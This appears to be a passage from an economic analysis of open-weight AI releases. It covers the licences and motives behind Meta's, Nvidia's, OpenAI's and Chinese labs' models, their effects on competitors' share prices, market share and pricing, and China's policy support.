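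Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* with that release in July 2024. His main commercial point was that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). An open release would undercut a company that relied on such sales.

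Zuckerberg also wanted to keep Meta from ever depending on a competitor's platform again. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he called this a "major reason" for his support of open models, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. He expected outsiders to make Llama better and cheaper to run, since Meta had already saved billions by publishing its server designs and letting suppliers standardise on them. He thought any lead Meta gave away would be short anyway, because the leading developers were so close together.

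Training the 405-billion-parameter model cost little for a company of Meta's size. It took about 31 million processor-hours, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $62 million, or a little over three hours of Meta's 2024 revenue. Salaries, experiments and failed attempts would raise the figure several times over, but Meta wanted the model for its own apps anyway, so publishing it added little to the cost.

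Meta's gain from giving models away is harder to identify than a cloud company's, because Meta was not renting out computing. Cheap models help people make posts and advertisements for its apps. A good free model also limits what OpenAI or Google could charge Meta later.

According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), doubters thought Meta gave its models away because it had come late to AI and hoped that free access to a powerful model would make the field more competitive. This fits Habibi's finding that the further ahead a model is, the less likely its company is to open it. But lateness can't be the whole explanation, because Meta was still trying to catch up in April 2026, when it launched a closed model.

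### What the licences protected

Anyone could download Llama 2, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it. The limit affected only a few companies that rivalled Meta's apps in size, such as Google, Apple and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Meta kept the same limit for Llama 4 in 2025 and counted users in the month before the release, as IntuitionLabs explains. A start-up that later grew past 700 million would therefore keep its rights to the model.

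Meta also barred developers from using Llama 2's answers to improve other language models, a rule it relaxed with Llama 3.1. Because of such restrictions, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, objected in July 2023 to Meta's use of the term.

Even then, Meta took a share of the revenue of some companies that hosted Llama for paying customers, as a court filing that became public in March 2025 showed. The amounts were trivial compared with its advertising income, so Zuckerberg's point in the letter was broadly right when he made it.

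### Meta begins to sell models

Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, and the version people could download did worse. Zuckerberg then rebuilt the company's AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

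The group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026. According to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*, the model was closed, but Meta gave selected partners a private preview through a programming interface and said it might open later versions. In July Meta added a paid tier for developers, which *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026) linked to the company's search for ways to earn money from AI. According to the hosting company Vercel, Meta also sells a cheaper tier of Muse Spark 1.2 to customers who let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. Meta cannot collect that data from people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

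On 10 August Zuckerberg announced a return to open weights. Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune (2026). Meta released the weights on 15 October, three days after launching two stronger closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full.

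| Date | Model | Weights | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | For approved researchers, then leaked | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Public | Free, except for companies with over 700 million users |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Public | Same limit; answers may train other models |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Public | Same limit; no licence for companies based in the EU |
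| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Private preview for partners, paid tier from July |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Public | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Paid access |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Public | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |

Wang explained that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Both safety and commercial motives would lead a company to keep its strongest model closed, so that choice alone doesn't reveal Meta's motive. The two-month wait for the promised weights doesn't reveal it either, because Meta spent some of that time on extra safety training and also had a better product to sell by the end.

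The licence is more informative because it contains a term with no safety purpose. Developers may adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) gives the limit as $20 million a month and notes that other developers use similar terms to get a share of hosting revenue. Meta's 2023 licence kept rival platforms from using its models, while the 2026 licence lets it charge companies that sell hosted models, as Meta itself now does.

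Kitson also connects the open release with the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks. The exemption could help explain the release of Muse Glimmer, but it is a poor explanation for Muse Spark Open because, under the European Commission's guidelines, models do not qualify if their licences require some commercial users to seek separate terms.

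Publishing Muse Spark Open probably cost Meta few sales. In Meta's own tests, the model scored 76.4 on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 85, so customers who wanted a free model for coding already had a better one. Muse Spark Open did beat every rival Meta listed on a test of choosing and using software tools.

The release also weakens the reassurance that few people have the hardware to run very large open models. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two linked Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Retraining it to remove its safeguards would take much more hardware. Meta reported that the model had met its thresholds for release, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report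 and could not have withdrawn them if outside readers had found a mistake.

### Nvidia and the demand for chips

Nvidia's case is the simplest because its processors are a complement to almost every model, whoever publishes it. Nvidia began publishing its own family of models, Nemotron, well before Meta changed course. It released one with 340 billion parameters in June 2024 and several modified versions of Llama in early 2025. Nvidia built the Nemotron 3 series, which it announced in December 2025, from scratch.

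A small increase in demand for Nvidia's products would pay for the models it gives away. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia sold about $115 billion of data-centre products and kept roughly 75 cents of each dollar after the cost of making them. If a generation of Nemotron costs $500 million, Nvidia would recover that from $667 million of additional sales, or 0.6% of that year's data-centre sales. Its sales have grown greatly since then.

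A company's gain from a free model depends on its market share as much as its margin. In the earlier example of a competitive computing market, a company with a fifth of the market gained 90 from a free model, while one with four fifths would gain 360. Nvidia also keeps its CUDA programming software closed, much as Google kept the Play Store closed on top of open Android, and CUDA keeps customers from moving to other chips. Nvidia trains its larger Nemotron 3 models in a number format that its newest chips handle directly.

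However, a free model does not always raise demand for chips. If it needs a fifth as much computing per answer as earlier models, people must request more than five times as many answers before demand for chips rises. So far demand for answers has grown faster than efficiency, but this may not continue.

Besides weights, Nvidia publishes much of its training data, amounting to trillions of words and word fragments, along with training code, written recipes, and practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. This is far more than Meta releases. It also suits a chip company, because a customer with good data and a working recipe may decide to train a model as well as run one, and training takes a great many processors. Nvidia's licence terms are looser than Meta's but still not open source in the strict sense. A public database of software licences lists the NVIDIA Open Model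 License Agreement of 2025 as "Proprietary Free", and users lose their rights under the agreement if they remove a model's safety guardrails without a suitable replacement.

Nvidia does not need its own models to be the best. Riley reports figures from Meta in which Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of office-style tasks, and Muse Spark Open scored 61.8. But people who prefer Meta's model mostly run it on Nvidia's chips too. Nvidia also does not gain if OpenAI or Anthropic fails, since both are large customers. It gains from having many buyers, because a few very big ones can bargain over prices or design their own processors, as Google does. Nvidia's releases fit Spolsky's account more closely than any other American releases do, and they would make commercial sense even if no competitor lost money because of them.

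### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI does sell access to its models, so by Zuckerberg's reasoning it should keep them closed. Yet in August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger one could run on a single data-centre processor and, in OpenAI's tests, came close to o4-mini, which OpenAI was selling at the time.

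There is good evidence that OpenAI's release was defensive. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025. Within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and that not all his colleagues agreed. After OpenAI's release, he told CNBC that without it the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a major reason for the decision, though not the only one.

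A company can release a free model defensively and lose almost no revenue. Suppose customers value its best paid model at 100 and the best free model from anyone else at 80. The company can charge up to 20 more than it costs to use the free model. If it releases its own free model, also worth 80, it can still charge that premium of 20, and some developers who would have used the competitor's model will use its own instead. If its free model is worth 90, the premium falls to 10. OpenAI took little risk of this with gpt-oss. Two days later it released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, and it made the open models work with the same programming interface as its paid ones so that developers could switch to the paid ones easily.

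The open weights let OpenAI reach customers that its closed models could not, such as banks and governments that must keep their data on their own machines. They also let Amazon's cloud service offer an OpenAI model for the first time. OpenAI could have had these gains in any year since 2019, but the competition was new in 2025.

OpenAI also prepared for misuse more thoroughly than most publishers. It delayed the release for further testing and retrained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Even that version stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, and in biology it added only a little to what existing open models could do. OpenAI was assessing marginal risk, so other companies' releases helped determine what it considered acceptable.

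### How long a company keeps publishing

Meta's 2024 argument for giving its models away depended on the fact that it did not sell them, which later changed. Its capital spending was about $39 billion in 2024, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect $115 billion to $135 billion for that year. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) notes that subscriptions to Meta's Muse assistant could help pay for this. Once Meta had models to sell, publishing the best of them would have undercut its revenue, as Zuckerberg had said it would for closed companies.

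Developers who had built on Llama kept the files but had no claim to a successor, and many turned to Chinese models. By Lambert's count, without the models that Meta and the American start-up Reflection announced that week in October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open releases to customers who faced rising computing bills and wanted control of their models. That is again a business reason, and it will last as long as customers want that control.

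Governments that rely on private companies for open models should expect such reversals, even where they encourage the releases, as the US government does. They should also expect companies to reverse decisions to keep models closed. Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed by choice, and no outside rule would stop it from publishing the weights if a competitor's release made them worth little.

### Recruiting, standards, reputation and open science

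Companies have other reasons to publish, and Meta's changes of course offer a rough test of them. Many researchers like to work where they can publish, so open models should help with recruiting. But Meta hired most aggressively in the summer of 2025, just as it was moving away from openness. Very high pay may have made up for the secrecy. Most of the first Llama team had also left by then, despite Meta's earlier openness, and two had helped found Mistral, a French competitor.

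Zuckerberg hoped in 2024 that Llama would become a standard, as Linux had. For a while it did, and developers made thousands of variants and Nvidia built on it. The standard did not last, because developers can usually switch models with little work. By August 2026, Llama appeared to be heading for retirement, according to Jewish World Review. Llama.cpp, a program people wrote for Llama, now also runs Muse Spark Open and many of its Chinese competitors. Setting a standard was probably a real motive for Meta, but everyone who publishes models benefited.

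Reputation can explain why a company would publish a model, but not why it would publish its best one, since a small release earns much of the credit. Meta got headlines in August about its support for openness with a model that fits on a personal computer. Two mid-sized models served the same purpose for OpenAI, whose critics had long mocked its name. Western companies may benefit more from such releases, since Lambert finds that their open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

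Belief in open science is the hardest motive to test, because believers and opportunists both publish when it benefits them. Zuckerberg has argued for openness at length, most recently in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he describes a balance of power as the foundation of safety and rejects the idea that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that he has also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe." Yet Meta's new licence also applies its conditions to Muse Spark Open's answers, and Lambert thinks this leaves it legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those answers.

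A company committed to open science would also publish its data and methods so that others could check and repeat the work. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit with no chips or advertising to sell, does this with its OLMo models. Among the large companies, Nvidia comes closest to this standard, and it also gains the most when others train models.

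## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: what the releases did to competitors

Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI each had something else to sell when they published their models. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, had much less to sell besides their models. Both published models that came close to the best closed ones, DeepSeek with R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Share prices fell sharply around each release. After K3, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. If open models seriously damage closed competitors, the damage should show in how investors and customers reacted to these two releases, and in what the competitors did to their own prices.

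### Two models at very different prices

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion of them at each step, which made it cheap to run. It roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged developers about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's price per token (a word or piece of a word).

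DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million on computing for R1's base model and about $294,000 on the later stage in which the model learned to reason by trial and error. Taboga compares these figures with estimates for earlier American models, which ran from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek's figures left out earlier research and trial runs, and outside analysts soon questioned them.

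Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more linked processors. Moonshot conceded in the announcement that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Independent tests by Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 third with a score of 57, behind Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

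| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 20 January 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Parameters (used at each step) | 671 billion (37 billion) | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| OpenAI model for comparison | o1-preview, $15 / $60 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $5 / $30 |
| OpenAI's output price as a multiple | 27 | 2 |

Even the twofold difference for K3 overstates the saving, because K3 used many tokens to reach an answer. Artificial Analysis found that an average test task cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga compares the cost of running the whole set of tests and finds a larger saving of 29%. K3 was also less than half as fast. A few days after the launch, Artificial Analysis reported in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 cost more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on long office tasks and took nearly an hour per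 task.

### Why K3 fits the dumping story badly

Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K2.6 and almost four times that for its successor, K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that the new price was closer to that of Anthropic's mid-range models than to the deep discounts of earlier Chinese releases. A company trying to ruin its competitors by underselling them would be unlikely to raise its price so steeply as soon as it had a model good enough to take their customers.

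K3's licence limits who can profit from the model, although the weights were free and a competitor could still complain that Moonshot AI was giving away something expensive. A company can run K3 for its own purposes without paying, but one that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it, and predicts that Moonshot will get a share of the revenue. Meta used the same approach three months later with Muse Spark Open.

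These terms seem to have affected the price. Any cloud company could host R1, so competition kept its price close to the cost of renting processors. Willison (2026) observed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when Moonshot published K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged exactly what Moonshot did. Few companies had the hardware to run K3, which may also have kept the price up.

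R1's price looks more like dumping, but a low price can still be above cost. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese companies charged 10% to 20% of foreign prices for access to their models and still kept a gross margin of 20% to 40%. UBS attributed the lower prices to smaller models, fuller use of processors and cheaper electricity. Gross margin leaves out the cost of training, so these companies may still lose money overall. The estimate also dates from July 2026 and covers the whole industry, so it is weak evidence of DeepSeek's costs in early 2025.

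Moonshot had an ordinary business reason to publish its model weights. According to Interconnected, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Foreign programmers then discovered them. By June 2026 Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million, and after K3 it was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. In Qiu and colleagues' model, reputation is the only gain for a company with no other product, and it can evidently be worth a lot to an unknown start-up.

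### How share prices moved

Taboga compared share prices around the two releases. Investors reacted to R1 only after the first user figures and outside analyses had circulated, so he measured from the close on Friday 24 January 2025 to the close on Monday 27 January, a single day of trading. Investors reacted to K3 immediately, and he measured from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July.

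| | R1 window | K3 window |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Futures on OpenAI | no data | −5.0% |
| Futures on Anthropic | no data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
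| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The American stock market fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but different companies lost the most. Taboga reads R1 as news about the cost of making AI. If DeepSeek could train a leading model for a few million dollars, the industry might need far fewer chips, so investors sold Nvidia. K3 came with no such claim. Investors saw instead that customers had one more good supplier at roughly the existing price, which was worst for companies that sold similar models and little else.

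Those companies were Chinese. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, made GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until K3 beat it by six points. MiniMax sold the only leading open model that could process both pictures and video. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have large businesses in other fields. None of the three fell by more than 1.3%, and Xiaomi rose.

Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused these movements. Companies were reporting quarterly results during both windows. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. He warns that the models' effect could even have been larger than the falls, since good news could have hidden part of it. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are less reliable still, because they come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few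 trades can move the price.

Comparisons between similar companies over the same period are more reliable. A war or a bad week for chip stocks doesn't easily explain why Zhipu lost a third of its value while Alibaba lost almost nothing. MiniMax also fell heavily, which makes news about Zhipu alone a less likely explanation.

Nvidia lost market value in January 2025 because investors wrongly predicted that more efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. Its quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Demand for AI answers grew faster than efficiency, and reasoning models use more tokens per answer.

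### Forty-seven releases and the bond market

Two releases are a small sample, but *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The study focuses mainly on yields on US government bonds, the annual return investors require for lending to the government. Earlier work by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the release of leading models, almost all of them closed. Björkegren tested whether open models had the same effect.

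He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Many of these periods overlapped, so he could not simply average them. Instead, he used a regression to estimate separately how open and closed releases affected yields on each day of the window, relative to the general trend.

Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. If both kinds of release had the same effect, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and Björkegren could not distinguish it from the trend in some of his checks. He found no consistent sign that the developer's country, the model's test scores or its distance from the best model explained the gap.

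We can learn little from this result about harm to competitors. Björkegren also found that shares of large American technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones in 2023 and 2024. Over the full period, the difference disappeared for the S&P 500 and slightly reversed for Google and Amazon. He considers these figures too noisy to support a conclusion.

Bond yields could rise because open models lead many more companies to borrow and invest, or because investors expect faster growth or a greater chance of catastrophe. These explanations all depend on companies choosing release dates independently of other news that moves bonds. The study suggests that investors distinguish between open and closed models, so it is risky to treat R1 and K3 like any other AI announcements. But the sample ends before K3 and leaves out Moonshot and Zhipu.

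### Where developers sent their work

OpenRouter sells access to models from nearly every major developer, and customers can switch between them by changing one line of text. Taboga used OpenRouter's records to track the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | Tokens, all models | Tokens, four US labs' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
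| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four labs lost almost two thirds of their share while use of their models grew nearly fortyfold. Had they kept their 64% share, they would have processed 37 trillion tokens in July 2026 instead of 13 trillion. The difference overstates their loss, because much of the extra traffic would not exist at higher prices.

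A steady supply of cheap Chinese models explains the fall in the labs' share better than either release does. The share hardly moved in the year after R1. Nearly all of the fall came in the following six months, and the last week in the table ended just before Moonshot published K3's weights. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that Chinese open models went from as little as 1.2% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025, and that open models kept their gains after the excitement of each launch. From February 2026, Chinese models had at least 30% of American companies' OpenRouter tokens every week, with a peak of 46%, according to CNBC figures quoted by Park in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token*.

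Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Taboga cites an MIT Sloan School of Management estimate that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although the average prices he gives, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, imply about eight times. Open models reached some 90% of closed models' performance. If the sixfold difference still held in July 2026 and all models from outside the four labs were open, the labs' 23% of tokens would have brought in 64% of the spending. The real figure depends on current prices, but spending data suggest a similar gap between usage and revenue. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese, but that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds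 of task.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who want to be able to switch models, so these figures probably overstate the labs' overall losses.

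Zhang and colleagues used the same marketplace to measure how quickly leading models lose their share of revenue. A leading model had lost half its share twelve weeks after its launch period, and 96% after a year. Newer models from other companies, including American companies with closed models, took about four fifths of the lost share, while price competition accounted for almost none. A closed model's revenue share therefore shrinks fast even without open releases, which add to already severe pressure. But the market was growing so quickly that the typical leading model still on sale a year later earned about as much as before.

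How quickly a leading model lost share also varied by task. In programming, it lost half its share of tokens in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation there was no decline. Programmers constantly test new models and can check whether the code works, which may be why they leave soonest.

### The American price cuts of 2026

Zhang and colleagues found that companies rarely change the price of a closed model after launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed the price of GPT-5.6 three weeks after launching it, and Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase.

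| Date | Change | New price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in the series, by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cut the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% | $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancelled an increase for Claude Sonnet 5 | stays at $2 / $10 instead of $3 / $15 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cut GPT-5.6 Sol, until at least 21 November | $4 / $20 |

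OpenAI made its first cuts three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the price war to customers leaving for Chinese models. Anthropic gave no reason for cancelling its price increase, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. OpenAI attributed its cuts to efficiency in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), citing gains that included a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model and an improvement of more than 15% in how efficiently it produces tokens. Even if those two savings are entirely separate, they come to about 30%, so an 80% cut needed other savings, a smaller profit margin, or both.

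Competition from other American companies is another possible cause of OpenAI's price cut for Luna. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) describes how models nearly as good as the best became two to three times cheaper in mid-July, mostly because of closed models from OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. OpenAI did not need to lower the price to undercut Luna's closest Chinese equivalent, Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The two models had the same score, and Luna already cost $0.21 per test task, compared with $0.32 for GLM-5.2.

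OpenAI may have set Luna's price to match a weaker open model. An 80% reduction takes Luna's cost per task to about four cents, which is what Artificial Analysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This doesn't prove what OpenAI intended, but it suggests that Chinese prices influenced the size of the cut. The later cut to GPT-5.6 Sol also narrowed its price gap with K3. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called that price promotional, so OpenAI kept the option of raising it again.

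Chinese open models therefore probably account for part of the price cuts. The rest probably came from competition among American labs and lower serving costs. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed. Customers pay less whatever the cause, as buyers did in the worked example when a free model appeared.

### What protects the closed labs

Most customers buy a working service, and the model is only one part of it. Taboga lists the other parts of a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Software gives the model the right documents, lets it use tools and handles its mistakes, while the provider supplies processors, support and a promise to keep the service running. A company that downloads weights still has to find or build all of this.

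Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of announcing K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. As a result, some people who preferred K3 to an American service could not subscribe. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to meet the demand, which is one practical advantage of an open release for a developer with few chips. Those companies needed enough linked processors to run K3, and large ones also needed a contract with Moonshot.

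Customers also have reasons to stay with their current provider. They have connected their databases and other programs to one company's tools, set up permissions, and written tests around one model's behavior. Switching takes staff time, and the new model may fail in unfamiliar ways. These obstacles matter less as a customer's bill grows. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

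Banks, hospitals and government offices often need a supplier that accepts legal responsibility and can show where their data goes. Chinese suppliers face a further difficulty because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence. An organisation can avoid sending data to China by running the weights on its own machines, but it then has to judge the model's behaviour for itself. Moonshot warned that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous.

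The American labs can also train better models on years of customers' conversations and corrections, though competitors may gain some of that benefit through distillation. They can respond quickly to a strong release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3, at half the price of Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 51 to K3's 44 on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, and at its lowest effort setting it cost $1.10 per task to K3's $2.00, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. Customers who had waited a week would have had less reason to switch to K3.

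None of these protections is permanent, because cloud companies can supply the processors and the contracts, and other developers are building free tools for open models. A small closed lab without a popular product has few of these protections.

### Who lost, and how much

Anthropic is the most useful American case because it depends on selling its models and has no search engine, social network or chip business. Futures on Anthropic fell only 1.8% in the K3 window, slightly more than the S&P 500 and far less than Zhipu. These futures are weak evidence, but such a small drop does not suggest that investors expected K3 to destroy the business of selling closed models.

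The evidence supports a narrower harm to the American labs. They have lost much of the routine work of developers who can switch easily, and they charge less for their cheaper models than they had planned. Both losses reduce the money available for training, and a long price war could make them serious. So far the market has grown enough that the labs' total traffic has still risen, though their profits on that traffic are not public.

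Zhipu and MiniMax had the largest recorded share-price losses after K3's release. Both are Chinese companies that also publish open weights, and a better open model took away their main attraction. If anyone intended K3 as an attack on American AI companies, it hurt Chinese ones more, at least by share price.

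## China's support for open models: when release pays for a state

The losses of Zhipu and MiniMax do not rule out a hostile plan by the Chinese government, because a government can value benefits that no single company receives. Cheap models may help China's cloud companies, its factories and its standing abroad. They may also weaken American AI companies, and some American writers believe that China intends this. Whether they are right depends on what the government does to cause the releases and on whether the releases would be worthwhile for China even if they did not weaken American companies.

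### What the government funds, encourages and permits

The main policy statement is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as the AI+ plan. The State Council, China's central government, wants AI devices and software agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. In the plan, it promises to support open-source communities and reward their contributors, and it encourages universities to count such work towards students' credits and professors' achievements. It also calls AI an international public good and promises to help poorer countries use it. A related plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, includes the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

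The AI+ plan uses the words "support" and "encourage" but does not order the publication of any model. Official enthusiasm for open source predates the plan. Graham Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the government's standard phrase about open source to its 2017 AI plan.

Most of the public money goes to things that every AI company needs. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The government also subsidises customers' use of models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a study by India's Takshashila Institution, reports that provinces hand out vouchers for 20 to 50% of the cost of renting computing to train a model. A company can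 use cheap power and vouchers for closed models as well as open ones.

Less money is set aside for openness. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested "millions" in open-source AI, while Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training one leading open model in 2026 costs around $200 million. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that the state has mainly created good conditions for open models and has seldom paid their developers directly. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success. China's premier invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model attracted attention. Zhipu, by contrast, has state investors.

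There is no good public evidence that the government directs companies to publish their models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the day before Xi Jinping, China's leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* says the timing looked coordinated, but a start-up has an obvious reason to announce its best model just before the country's biggest AI event, even if nobody asks it to. Several large companies have also kept their best models closed, apparently without punishment.

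Webster points out that Beijing could stop any Chinese company from releasing weights, by law or by other means, so officials must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. Deliberate encouragement makes a release state-backed in the sense used here, but permission alone doesn't, because then every American release would count too. Most of the strong Chinese releases are therefore state-backed, but only through encouragement and general subsidies.

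### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi first attended the conference in person on 17 July 2026. According to the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing." He then said that AI must always remain under human control, with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse. Near the end, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control."

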